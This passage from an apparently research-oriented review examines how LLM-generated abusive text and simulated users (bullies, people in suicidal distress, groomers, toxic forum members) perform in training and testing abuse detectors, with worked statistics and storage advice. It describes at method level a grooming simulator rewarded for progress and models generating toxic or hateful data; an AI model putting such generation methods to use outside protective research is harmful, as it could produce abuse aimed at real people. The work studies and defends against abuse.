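6. Train the detector, using a separate set of texts to decide when to stop.
7. Test it on text written by people, none of which the team used in an earlier step.

Filtering generated texts can remove the examples a detector most needs to learn from. In *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) adapted versions of GPT-3 to six existing collections and generated about 40,000 toxic and 40,000 non-toxic texts for each. They kept a text only if a classifier trained on the original collection gave it the intended label with at least 70% confidence. For one collection of tweets, only 1,521 of 42,540 toxic texts passed this filter.

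Adding the generated texts that passed the filter to the training data did not improve detection on the four hate speech collections, though it helped modestly with patronising language. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that GPT-3's safety measures kept it from writing new kinds of hate. Their filter may also have limited the gains, because it kept only texts that the old classifier already recognised, and a new classifier could learn little from those.

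A detector's test score can be inflated if the test data was also used to develop the detector. Zhang and colleagues used posts from HateXplain to decide how many of their automatic judges had to agree before a text counted as hateful, and later used HateXplain as one of their tests. They chose only one setting this way, so the effect is probably small. A team that borrows phrases from real messages for its prompts and then tests on the same messages could inflate its score much more.

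### How much a synthetic message is worth

To find out whether synthetic text can replace real text, researchers train the same detector twice and test both versions on the same real messages:

gap = score after training on real text − score after training on synthetic text

In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with the role-played bullying chats that some of the same researchers later compared with chats by GPT-4o, Grok and Llama. An industry partner wanted software that could run on a child's phone, so the researchers used BERT, a small language model, to label single messages as harmful or harmless. They had 1,314 real messages for training, 439 for tuning and 439 for testing. Because results vary with the random starting point, they trained at least 45 copies of each version and averaged the scores.

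The table also includes the macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless messages, giving the two classes equal weight even though harmful messages are rarer.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages, labelled by people | 81.5% | 77.0 |
| Real messages, labelled by Llama | 79.1% | 73.5 |
| Llama's messages, twice as many | 75.8% | 67.0 |
| Llama's messages, same number | 73.4% | 63.3 |
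| GPT-4o's messages, same number | 70.2% | 45.1 |
| Grok's messages, same number | 52.2% | 51.6 |

With equal numbers of messages, the gap for Llama is 81.5 − 73.4 = 8.1 points. The second row shows that replacing the human labels with Llama's accounts for 2.4 points of this gap. Replacing the messages as well accounts for the other 5.7, so most of the loss came from the messages Llama wrote.

Accuracy alone makes the synthetic data look better than it was. A detector that labelled every test message harmless would be right 69.7% of the time and have a macro-F1 of 41. The detector trained on GPT-4o's messages did only slightly better. The one trained on Grok's messages was less accurate than labelling everything harmless but had a higher macro-F1 than the GPT-4o one, probably because it flagged far too many messages. This fits the later finding that GPT-4o toned the bullying down while Grok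 exaggerated it.

Kazemi and colleagues also trained the detector on smaller samples of real messages. With a fifth of the real messages, about 263, it reached 73.7% accuracy, about the same as with 1,314 messages generated by Llama. Matching the accuracy from one real message therefore took roughly five synthetic ones. Matching the macro-F1 took about ten, since the 263 real messages gave 67.7 and 2,628 synthetic ones gave 67.0.

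The results could be worse for other kinds of bullying, because the prompts described the same four situations that the children had acted out. A team studying unfamiliar bullying would not have that advantage. The test set is also small. A difference of 2.4 points is 10 or 11 messages, so the apparent drop from using Llama's labels could be largely chance, whereas the 8.1-point gap is about 36 messages.

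A team that has real messages but can't ask people to read them all should therefore try labeling them with a model before generating new ones. GPT-4o also did well as a detector, with 83.1% accuracy, but it is far too large to run on a phone.

### The cost of generated insults

Pletenev and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained models to rewrite abusive text politely, but the headline loss of about 30% is in a score that combines politeness, fluency and how well the rewrite kept the meaning. Training such a model requires pairs of abusive and polite sentences. The researchers started with polite or at least non-abusive sentences and had altered versions of Llama, Qwen and Cogito write the abusive halves. They then trained the same rewriting model on each set of pairs and tested it on human-written abuse.

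The score was 0.481 with human-written pairs. It was 5% to 11% lower, between 0.428 and 0.459, when the models added abuse to the neutral sentences from the same human-written collection. It fell by 25% to 33%, to between 0.322 and 0.362, only when the models started from negative film reviews.

The researchers blame a narrow vocabulary of insults. The human-written abuse contained 390 distinct insults, and the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. But the film-review sets averaged about 360, compared with 326 for the sets that did better, so a shortage of distinct insults can't explain the largest losses. A better explanation may be that the models often changed what a review meant when they made it abusive, which lowered the meaning score from 0.634 with human pairs to between 0.472 and 0.559 with the film reviews. The reviews also differ from the sentences in the test.

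The loss of 5% to 11% is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the generated insults themselves. Repetition may explain some of this loss. In one of Qwen's sets, a single swear word appears 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human-written data appears 6,080 times.

### Where PersonaHate helped

Zhang and colleagues designed *PersonaHate* to produce variety. To choose the 2,285 speaker profiles, they repeatedly picked the profile least similar to any they had already chosen, which kept common types such as the angry political commentator from dominating. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six automatic judges labelled it hateful. When people checked 400 texts, their majority label matched the judges' label on 87% of them.

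More varied training data improved the detector even when the number of texts stayed the same. A detector trained on 2,000 texts by one model about one group had an average F1 of 64.5, compared with 72.6 for a detector trained on 2,000 texts by eight models about 34 groups.

The improvement from adding *PersonaHate* to an existing detector depends on which tests are included. The table shows the change in F1 separately for the model-written HateBenchSet and the three human-written tests.

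| Detector | Model-written test | Average of three human-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.5 | +7.7 |

The first four detectors had already been trained on existing abuse datasets, and training on the synthetic texts barely improved their performance on human-written text. Llama is a general model without such training, so it had more to learn. Some of its gain may come from learning how researchers distinguish hateful text from harmless text.

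The study does not include a copy of Llama trained on an equal number of real posts, so it doesn't measure the gap between real and synthetic training data. The closest available comparison is between two detectors of similar design. Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 hate speech collections, averaged 77.1 on the human-written tests before any *PersonaHate* training. An ordinary RoBERTa model trained only on *PersonaHate* averaged 70.4. Most of that difference comes from one collection of tweets, and Cardiff-RoBERTa is built on a model of Twitter language, so the comparison is weak evidence about synthetic text in general.

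Cardiff-RoBERTa gained much more from synthetic text on unfamiliar subjects. Training on the 540 synthetic texts about six newer topics, such as masks and vaccines, raised its F1 on the study's test of those topics from 61.1 to 72.7. Training on the larger *PersonaHate* set slightly lowered its average on older human-written tests.

Studies of synthetic abuse disagree partly because synthetic text can help a detector a great deal when it has been trained on few examples of a type of abuse, but very little when it has already been trained on thousands of real ones. Results also depend on how researchers produce the text. In *ToxiGAN*, text from models such as GPT-4 improved detectors less consistently than text from the study's own guided method. The researchers suspect that safety training kept the models from writing explicitly toxic text.

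### Suicide-related posts and the test set

The same approach can fill gaps in data about suicide. *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2025) compares the topics of Reddit posts with the risk factors described in 51 psychology reviews. Its main collection had 490 entries, each combining one user's posts. An automatic topic search found 98 entries about depression, five about bullying and none about racism, although the reviews link racism to suicidal thoughts.

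The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate 748 posts on the missing subjects. Two experts checked the labels and changed about 10% of them. The researchers then combined the generated posts with part of the real training data and tested classifiers on both real and synthetic posts. The F1 score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 on real posts and from 0.70 to 0.90 on synthetic posts.

The real test set had only 98 entries, a fifth of the collection, so the improvement there depends on a handful of people and could be chance. The much larger improvement on synthetic posts mostly shows that a classifier trained on generated posts gets better at recognising generated posts. Reporting only the synthetic result would make the method seem five times as effective.

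Researchers should therefore keep synthetic text out of any test set meant to measure performance on human writing. In the *PersonaHate* study, Cardiff-RoBERTa gained 4.4 points on the synthetic HateBenchSet but became slightly worse on human writing, a decline that a team testing only on HateBenchSet would have missed. Synthetic tuning sets can also overstate performance. Kazemi and colleagues often saw accuracy above 90% on synthetic tuning messages, but usually below 83% on real ones.

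The rule leaves a problem, because the real test set has the same gaps as the real training data. If it contains no posts about racism, researchers can't use it to measure whether the classifier now recognises suicidal posts about racism better, which was the purpose of generating such posts. Ghanadian and colleagues would need real posts on the missing subjects to test this. Even 50 would be useful, and researchers could look for them in communities where people discuss those subjects, with the permission and care such posts require.

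The university team's own test consists mostly of generated messages, so it can expose weaknesses in the detector but can't show how well the detector would catch real stalkers.

### Checking how close the text is to human writing

Before training on synthetic text, a team can check how varied it is. A common measure of variety is

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

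The phrase "leave me alone, leave me alone" has six words, three of them distinct, so its distinct-1 is 0.5. It has five two-word sequences, three of them distinct, so its distinct-2 is 0.6. Longer collections repeat more words, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size. Using 7,838 texts from each collection, Zhang and colleagues found a small difference in distinct-2, with 0.345 for *PersonaHate* and 0.325 for HateBenchSet.

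Counting different words does not reveal whether a model uses one of them nearly all the time. Shannon entropy, which Ghanadian and colleagues used, does:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … + pₙ log₂(1/pₙ)

where each p is the share of the text that one word makes up. Suppose two models each use ten insults. If the first uses them equally often, its entropy is 3.32. If the second uses one insult 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its entropy is only 0.72.

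Flawed text can score high for variety. Among the models used to generate HateBenchSet, OPT produced the texts that differed most from one another in meaning, but many were fragments or contained pieces of the prompt. The team should read a sample of the texts before treating a high score as a good result.

Researchers can also check whether readers can tell synthetic text from real text. In the ToxiGen study, most readers took 90.5% of the statements for human writing. But GPT-3 had written all 792 statements in the sample, so a reader who always answered "human" would have produced an even higher figure. Zhang and colleagues mixed generated and human-written texts. Their readers took 59.0% of the generated texts and 77.5% of the human ones for human writing, so they could tell the difference some of the time.

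A classifier can find differences between real and synthetic messages that people miss. The team mixes equal numbers of each, trains a classifier on half of the mix to guess the source, and tests it on the other half. If it is right about 50% of the time, it has found no usable difference. If it is right 95% of the time, the team should find out why. The classifier may be relying only on quotation marks that the model puts around its messages, which the team can remove. If it relies on the absence of spelling mistakes or private references, the synthetic messages lack something that real ones have. This check needs hundreds of real messages, so the 40 from the helpline workers would not be enough.

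Paired rewriting needs fewer examples. Researchers have a model rewrite real messages, then compare how a system responds to the two versions of each. Since both versions are about the same thing, a difference in the response is more likely to come from the style. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* tested nine chatbots on both versions of 184 posts, using nine ordinary tasks such as translating or summarising the post. Vicuna showed the largest difference, producing harmful output on an average of 4.10 tasks with the real posts and 4.01 with the rewrites.

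None of the differences was significant, but that does not prove the two versions are equivalent, since a study may be too small to detect a difference that matters. The researchers do not name their statistical test, give a margin of error or say how large a difference they would consider important.

Suppose the university team runs its detector on 184 such pairs. It catches only the real version in 15 pairs and only the synthetic version in 12. The detection rate is 1.6 points higher for real messages, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −3.9 to 7.2 points. The difference is not significant, but this doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent, because the detector might do 7 points better on real messages.

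To show equivalence, the team has to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 5 points in either direction, and then show that the whole range lies within that limit. With 630 pairs and the same proportions, the range would be −1.4 to 4.6, and the team could claim equivalence, but only for that detector and that kind of message. The published comparison measured how chatbots respond to a post, so it can't show whether a detector trained on the rewrites would work as well as one trained on the originals.

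### Retraining the platform's detector

The evidence supports adding generated messages to real ones where real examples are rare. It gives little reason to replace real training messages that the platform already has, and no reason to replace real test messages.

If the platform holds reported messages that it may lawfully use, it should set some aside for testing before anyone uses them to write prompts. It can then train one version of the detector on the remaining real messages and another on the same messages plus the generated ones. The helpline workers' 40 messages should stay in the test and be scored separately, because they represent the severe cases that the reports may lack. The platform can't use the messages the detector missed to show that retraining worked, since the new version was trained on them.

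The comparison has to include false alarms. Suppose a platform handles a million private messages a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. Retraining the detector raises the number of abusive messages it catches from 600 to 660, but also raises its false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.6%. The platform would then wrongly flag about 1,000 more ordinary messages a day to catch 60 more abusive ones. That might be acceptable if a flag only offers the recipient a way to report the sender, but not if it blocks the message.

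The generated training messages should also include harmless ones, such as ordinary quarrels between former partners, written by the same models with the same settings. If every generated message in the training data is abusive and every harmless one is real, the detector can do well by learning to recognise a model's style. It would then miss threats that people typed themselves and flag a polite apology drafted with a chatbot.

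## Simulating people in distress, offenders and hostile communities

Researchers can test a detector on a fixed set of messages, but they need participants who respond to events to study whether a chatbot detects a user's growing despair or how forum members react to an insult. When it would be wrong to involve real people, researchers use simulated users. Their findings are then claims about how people behave, which are harder to check than claims about text.

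### How a simulated user is built

Researchers start with a written profile of the person the model will play. For the VERA-MH suicide-risk test, clinicians wrote ten profiles, each with an age, a gender, an ethnicity, symptoms, one of four levels of suicide risk, and one of three levels of openness about that risk. The profile serves as the model's instructions for the whole conversation.

Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, built a more elaborate version to test chatbots as therapists for people with alcohol use disorder. They combined five types of patient, taken from a large US survey, with three stages of readiness to change, which gave 15 profiles. Each simulated patient also has a hidden state, made up of scores from 1 to 5 for ten psychological qualities such as hopelessness, craving and confidence in being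 able to abstain. The chatbot under test never sees these scores. After each of its messages, the model playing the patient works through five steps:

1. Interpret the message in the light of the patient's beliefs and the conversation so far.
2. Raise or lower the ten scores.
3. Write a short explanation of what changed and why.
4. Choose a way of coping, such as changing the subject or venting.
5. Write the patient's reply.

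A simulated patient who believes they are beyond help might see advice to stop drinking completely as an impossible demand. In that case, the patient's hopelessness score rises from 4 to 5, and they reply curtly. Between sessions, a model generates a diary of the patient's week and determines whether there was a serious setback, such as a relapse.

The hidden state is meant to keep the patient consistent, and it lets researchers trace a bad outcome to a particular exchange. But a language model assigns the scores to a character, so a rise in "hopelessness" is part of the story the model generates.

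A simulated user can look realistic without behaving like the people it represents. For example, one who politely accepts every helpline number might seem natural in any single conversation but make a chatbot look far more helpful than it is. A clinician can judge from one transcript whether such a patient could exist, but finding out how often real patients say the same things, or how they react to a clumsy answer, requires a comparison with real patients.

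### People in distress

Bentley and colleagues checked whether the VERA-MH users conveyed the level of suicide risk intended in their design. Clinicians read the conversations and rated each user's risk, and the team left out the ratings of one clinician who had helped write the user profiles. Of the remaining 208 ratings, 71.6% matched the intended risk. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician rated the risk lower than intended, usually by one level.

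The models may have softened the users' despair, much as they soften insults. The clinicians may also have set a higher threshold for "high risk" than the people who wrote the profiles, or some users may not have revealed enough within the 20-turn limit. Whatever the cause, results for "high-risk users" partly reflect how chatbots treat users who seem to be at lower risk.

Openness was a bigger problem. The clinicians' ratings matched the intended level in only 36.5% of 178 cases, when picking one of the three levels at random would match in about a third. They rated users as more open than intended and less open than intended about equally often. Risk is hardest for chatbots to detect in people who only hint at it, so a test needs users who reliably stay guarded. Bentley and colleagues accept that this result reduces confidence in the test.

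The clinicians found the simulated users' overall presentation mostly realistic (median 4 out of 5) and their communication less so (median 3). The clinicians' main complaint was that the users repeated themselves. The choice of model also seemed to matter, as communication ratings averaged 2.52 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.21 for Gemini 3. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said, which appears to help, but the clinicians rated the earlier version.

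This limits what the safety scores can show about particular kinds of user. It doesn't make the scores wrong, because the clinicians and the LLM judge scored what happened in the transcript rather than what the profile specified.

Steenstra and colleagues report more favourable ratings. Six professionals and three graduate students with experience or knowledge of treating substance use reviewed 30 sessions and gave the patients an overall score of 3.77 out of 5. They gave the lowest score (3.47) for whether the patient could be mistaken for a real one and the highest (4.27) for whether the diary and setbacks made clinical sense. One reviewer said a patient talked "like a dramatic Disney movie". Another described a patient and chatbot stuck arguing in metaphors, and a third noticed that a patient supposedly ready to change sounded hopeless.

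These raters had also read the profile, the hidden scores and the explanations for every change, and they had no real transcripts for comparison. People who have been told why a patient is defensive will probably find the defensiveness more convincing. The score is therefore not evidence that these patients are more lifelike than VERA-MH's users.

The team's other check was partly circular. Each simulated patient filled in standard clinical questionnaires, and the answers about hopelessness correlated at 0.97 with the hopelessness score in the profile, but the model had that score in its instructions. The correlation shows that the model can turn a description into matching answers, which is useful, but not that real patients with the same history would answer that way.

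The simulation can at least detect very bad therapy. Steenstra and colleagues included a chatbot instructed to shame its patients, and every simulated patient left treatment after one session. Smaller differences between chatbots are harder to interpret, because a language model determined what happened to the patients between sessions. The transcript of a simulated suicide attempt is worth reading, but researchers can't use the number of such attempts to estimate how many real patients would come to harm.

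#### What real conversations add

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) evaluated Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes it. They ran Ash and several general-purpose models on four published sets of test prompts, then searched 20,000 conversations between real users and Ash for suicidal thoughts and self-harm and checked how Ash had responded. They did not directly compare simulated users with real ones.

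Every model scored close to 100% on two of the four test sets, so these had become too easy to be informative. Real users were less predictable, and one had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, Ash's separate safety classifier missed the meaning, but the chatbot recognised it and offered crisis resources. Prompting a model with a profile that specifies "low disclosure" is unlikely to produce such a personal code.

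Risk was also much rarer in the real conversations than in a typical simulation. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of them, or 1%. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians saw some suicide risk in 86% of their ratings. Concentrating risky cases saves work, because at a rate of 1% a team would have to collect about 9,000 real conversations to get 90 risky ones. But it understates the share of alarms that would be false in real use. In the 600 conversations, the LLM judge flagged all six risky ones and five harmless ones, so only 55% of its alarms were correct. With the same error rates on a collection in which 86% of users were at risk, more than 99% of its alarms would be correct.

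The audit also has limitations. Detecting all six cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 54%. Ash offered crisis resources in all six, but clinicians found three other conversations about self-harm in the audit in which it had not. The sample covers only users who agreed to share their data, and they may differ from those who didn't.

With users' consent, developers of simulated users could measure how often people in such conversations state a risk outright, hint at it, or later take back what they said. They could then check whether their simulated users do each about as often.

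### Offenders

Researchers can study conversations that patients agree to share, but they can't ask an offender to groom a child so that they can record it. An and colleagues therefore built StagePilot from chat logs from the mid-2000s, in which offenders talked to adult decoys posing as children.

The system divides grooming into six stages, from getting acquainted to trying to arrange a meeting. One component selects the next stage, and a language model writes the message. The researchers prepared the training data by having two language models label every line of the logs with a stage. They kept only the lines with consistent labels, about 60% of 1.1 million. The lines they dropped may well have been the ambiguous ones, such as a friendly question about school that could belong to several stages. That ambiguity is part of what makes grooming hard to recognise.

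The researchers then compared several ways of choosing the next stage, with 100 simulated conversations for each. The version that imitated the logs reached the last stage in 52 conversations but completed it in only 5. The best version, trained with rewards for progress and for friendly replies from the teenager, reached it in 95 and completed it in 91. It also needed about half as many turns.

The higher number shows that the software learned what the researchers rewarded, but not that it behaves more like an offender. The slower version may have matched the pace of the logs more closely, or its conversations may simply have lost direction. The professionals who reviewed excerpts thought the conversations moved too fast, which suggests that rewarding progress made them less realistic in at least one respect.

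The simulated teenager makes the 91% success rate even harder to interpret. The teenager's instructions are fixed, and only the groomer's progress or the turn limit can end a conversation, so the teenager can't block the groomer or leave. Many real teenagers would do one of these or show the messages to a friend, so the rate is very weak evidence of how often grooming succeeds.

Six adults also read 30 excerpts and judged 81.6% of them human-like. They were judging whether the chats were natural and coherent, which is a reasonable test of whether the text is fluent enough for a lesson but can't show whether a real offender would have written it.

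Even a perfect imitation of the logs would share their limits. The logs include only offenders who approached a decoy, so more cautious ones may be missing. Unlike most children, the decoys had a reason to keep the conversation going. Slang and platforms have also changed in twenty years. StagePilot could still help teach people to recognise common tactics, but An and colleagues have not yet tested whether anybody learns from it. It would be a poor basis for estimating which children are most at risk, how long grooming takes, or what makes an offender give up.

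Researchers could answer some of those questions by studying police records or interviewing adult survivors, under the safeguards such work requires, but not by making a simulated groomer more persuasive.

### Hostile communities

Public forums leave records, so researchers can compare a simulated community with the original. Tomašević and colleagues did this for Voat's technology forum. The table shows average toxicity, scored by a classifier from 0 to 1.

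| Type of text | Simulated forum | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | About 0.19 |
| All texts | 0.143 | 0.119 |

The simulated forum was about 20% more toxic overall than the real one, but this figure combines opposite errors that partly cancel out. Simulated opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were only about 0.85 times as toxic. On the real forum, people mostly posted a link in neutral terms and then fought about it in the comments. The simulation would therefore mislead researchers studying whether moderators should review opening posts or comments.

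Tomašević and colleagues set the level of hostility themselves, at least in part. Each simulated user's profile included age, education, interests, right-of-centre politics and one of three levels of toxicity, with 80% of users assigned the lowest. In a separate ten-day test, using neutral profiles cut average toxicity by 46.7%. The researchers therefore don't claim that the forum's design produced the hostility. Anyone using such a simulation to argue that a ranking algorithm makes people angry would have to show that the effect persists when the profiles change.

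The simulated users also had no memory and saw at most three earlier messages in a thread, so they couldn't hold a grudge. Repeated exchanges between the same two users were rarer than on the real forum (5.9% of connections against 8.7%), and activity was spread more evenly. In a typical month, the most active 1% of users wrote 30.4% of the opening posts on the real forum, compared with 5.1% in the simulation. The simulation would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of banning the most active users.

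#### From too mild to too harsh

Models can make the opposite error when their instructions change. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 real users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. The models replied to the same posts as the users they imitated, so the researchers could compare the replies directly.

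In one version, the models knew only the user's political leaning. All six wrote few toxic replies, while about 5% of the real users' replies were toxic. In the other version, the models also saw the user's biography and 30 of their posts. Toxicity rose, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. The posts made the models less polite, but nearly all the models then tended to write replies that were more toxic than most of the posts they had seen from the same user.

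The models exaggerated politics in the same way. Given only the user's political leaning, DeepSeek wrote replies that fitted a Republican user about 45% of the time. With the example posts, this rose to 95%, but the share of neutral replies it wrote for neutral users fell from 71% to 13%. The models also relied on symbols such as emoji. Only about 13% of real posts contained an emoji, and DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. Nudo and colleagues call this "generative exaggeration" and found that it affected right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

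The models in the study are now old, and all the examples came from political arguments. Posts about football or children might have produced a less extreme picture of the same people. Still, the result explains why adding more information about a person doesn't necessarily make a simulation more accurate. A model picks up what is distinctive about somebody from thirty posts, and may then repeat it in every reply.

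Elsewhere, simulations usually made harmful behaviour too mild, as with GPT-4o's bullies and the unconvincing villains in role-play studies. The direction of the error depends on the model, the instructions and the kind of text, so a team can't correct for both errors with a fixed rule, such as treating every simulated message as worse than it looks. It has to measure the error in its own set-up, separately for each part of the simulation that matters to its conclusion.

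### Simulated people as research participants

Some researchers want to go further and replace participants in surveys and experiments with simulated people, or AI surrogates. Surrogates cost little, answer immediately and don't get fatigued by long questionnaires. They could also represent small or hard-to-reach groups and take part in experiments that would be unethical with people. This last advantage is the strongest for research on abuse, because nobody is hurt when a simulated teenager reads a cruel message.

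Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that the case for using models as surrogates for people depends on how researchers use the answers. A team can use them to find confusing questions or to choose the most promising of ten designs, then test that design with people. Mistakes at that stage waste some time. It is much riskier to show that a model matches people in one study and then treat its answers as evidence in another study that has no human participants.

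Language models have a mixed record of matching the results of human experiments. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Since most published findings report an effect, a method that nearly always produces one will agree with most of them. On sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the replication rate fell from 77% to 42%.

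Newer models can do well on a simple task. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some headlines carried a credibility label from an AI system. Three models then did the same rating task, using short descriptions of the same people. People rated headlines that favoured their own side about half a point higher than headlines that favoured the other. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of that gap, the smaller Gemma 2 reproduced 36%, and the very small Llama 3.2 showed no gap.

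The credibility label shifted all three models' ratings in the right direction, but by very different amounts. It accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in Llama's. A researcher who used only Llama would have concluded that credibility labels are very effective against misinformation. GPT-5.2's result is encouraging, but rating headlines is an easy case because the subject is familiar, the answer is a single number, and safety training is unlikely to make a model refuse or soften its answer.

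#### Whose views a surrogate gets wrong

Errors that fall mainly on certain groups can do more damage than errors spread evenly. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups defined by combinations of identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and rated white heterosexual men more positively. The distance between the human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for variation within the human ratings.

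Some of the gap may arise because participants in a study of stereotypes hide their prejudices, while a model may reflect what they would write anonymously. But a researcher who used the models to learn what people say about these groups would still get the wrong answer. In all five models, accuracy also varied between subgroups defined by disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status by more than the researchers' threshold for fair treatment.

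Surrogates can also misrepresent what members of a group say about themselves. Hullman and colleagues describe research in which a model asked to answer as a member of a group gave answers closer to outsiders' ideas of that group than to its members' own answers. Khan and colleagues use the term "epistemic injustice" for the systematic misrepresentation of groups in their role as sources of knowledge. If a platform designs its abuse-reporting tools around simulated transgender women, and the simulation reflects other people's assumptions, the tools may fail the people who receive much of the abuse.

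#### Why a high accuracy rate is not enough

Hullman and colleagues explain that a surrogate's answers can replace human ones without correction only if two conditions hold. The first is that the test questions were not in the model's training data. Otherwise the model may have memorised the published result, and its success is little evidence of how well it would answer new questions. Few developers of leading models publish their training data, so researchers can seldom check this.

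The second condition is that the model's errors don't change the quantity being studied. Suppose a simulation gets 90% of individual answers right, but most of its errors make women seem less frightened by threats than they are and men more frightened. These errors might cancel out in the overall average but still erase the difference between women and men that the study was meant to measure. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels were 90% accurate, but the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

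Researchers can establish the second condition only by comparing the simulation with human data on the question they are studying. They can then use the same data to correct the simulation.

### Correcting a simulation with human data

This correction is called statistical calibration. Researchers simulate a large number of people and also collect real answers from a smaller sample. They simulate each person in that sample too, so that every human answer has a simulated partner. The difference between the partners estimates the simulation's error, and the researchers remove that error from the large simulation:

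corrected estimate = large simulated mean + (human mean − simulated mean for the same people)

Suppose the platform in the earlier example considers adding a button that lets recipients report a message when the detector flags it. It wants to know how many would press the button after a mildly insulting message from a stranger. The university team simulates 10,000 adult users, and 30% of them report the message. It then shows the same message to 400 consenting adults. Of these, 25% report it, while the simulation predicted 32% for the same 400 people. The corrected estimate is

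0.30 + (0.25 − 0.32) = 0.23

The simulation predicted a reporting rate of 32% for the 400 volunteers, but the actual rate was 25%. The team therefore subtracts 7 percentage points from the 30% predicted for users in general, which gives 23%. This is slightly lower than the volunteers' rate because the simulation predicted slightly less reporting among users in general than among the volunteers.

The correction doesn't require an accurate simulation. It removes a constant bias however large that bias is. But the simulation makes the estimate more precise only if it also predicts which individuals will report. The approximate margin of error at 95% confidence is

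1.96 × √(v / N + w / n)

where N is the number of people in the large simulation, v is the variance of their simulated answers, n is the number of human volunteers, and w is the variance of the difference between each volunteer's real and simulated answers.

With the 400 volunteers alone, the margin of error would be 4.2 points. If the simulated results differ from the real ones for 15% of the volunteers, the corrected estimate has a margin of 3.8 points, about the same improvement as adding 90 volunteers. If they differ for 35%, the margin grows to 5.8 points, and the team would do better to ignore the simulation or give it less weight. Simulating more users costs little, but going from 10,000 to a million would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 volunteers.

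#### What the correction assumes

The volunteers must come from the same population as the simulated users, ideally as a random sample. If only confident people volunteer, the team will measure the simulation's error for confident people and apply it to everyone. The team must also use the same model, instructions and settings in both simulations.

As with a detector's test data, the team must not use the 400 answers to develop the instructions. The answers must also reflect how people behave outside the study. Volunteers who say they would report a message may not do so at home, and the correction brings the simulation closer to what people do in the study.

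#### When the human data is missing

These conditions can realistically be met for a mild insult, but they are much harder to meet for the subjects that make simulation attractive. Human data for checking a simulation is likely to be scarcest where the ethical reason for simulating people is strongest. The team can't send 400 women credible threats from their former partners to see how many press a button, and researchers can't give suicidal people a series of bad chatbot replies or let a groomer approach a sample of children.

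Existing records help in some cases. If the law and its users' consent allow it, the platform could count how many of the real threats its users received they reported. But it knows about most threats only because somebody reported them, so the records of recipients who stayed silent are missing not at random. A survey of people who have received threats could reach some of these recipients, though it would rely on their memory and willingness to take part.

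An error measured on mild messages may not apply to severe ones. Suppose the simulation also predicts that 30% of recipients would report a serious threat, and the team subtracts the 7 points measured on mild messages to get 23%. If the simulation actually underestimates reporting of threats by 10 points, the right answer is 40%, and the correction has made the estimate worse. Replication rates fall on sensitive subjects, which is a good reason to expect errors to differ in this way.

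Without suitable human data, the team should report the 30% as an uncorrected simulation result and leave off the margin of error, which would cover only chance variation among simulated people. The team can still use the conversations to prepare better questions. If many simulated recipients say they would not report a former partner for fear of making him angrier, the team can ask helpline workers and survivors whether this fear commonly stops people from reporting and what would make reporting feel safer.

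## Storing, releasing and reporting generated material

By this point the university team has several hundred invented threats, the prompts that produced them, and results that other researchers will want to check. It has to keep the results verifiable without exposing the threats to people who never agreed to read them.

### Storage and deletion

*HarmProfile*, a collection of synthetic harmful requests and replies, advises its users not to display the texts in logs, previews, notebooks or monitoring systems unless necessary. Text can leak from these places without anyone deciding to share it. A notebook, which combines code with its results, saves whatever the code last printed, and an error report may include the message that caused the error. Researchers can prevent most of these leaks by numbering the messages and having their programs print only the numbers.

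The messages should go in an encrypted folder outside the team's shared drive, where search tools and AI coding assistants can't read them. The prompts should go in a separate folder that fewer people can open, since raters need the messages but not the instructions for making more.

The terms in the University of Bamberg's *Donate or Create Dataset Request* tell researchers to store its datasets securely, limit access to people who need it, and delete the data when the project is complete and they no longer need it. Deletion has to include copies in backups and on raters' laptops. If the team encrypts every copy with the same key, destroying the key also makes forgotten copies unreadable, but it doesn't affect copies held by a provider whose hosted model labelled the messages. The team should delete the prompts too, because anyone with the prompts, the settings and an open-weight model can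 generate much the same messages.

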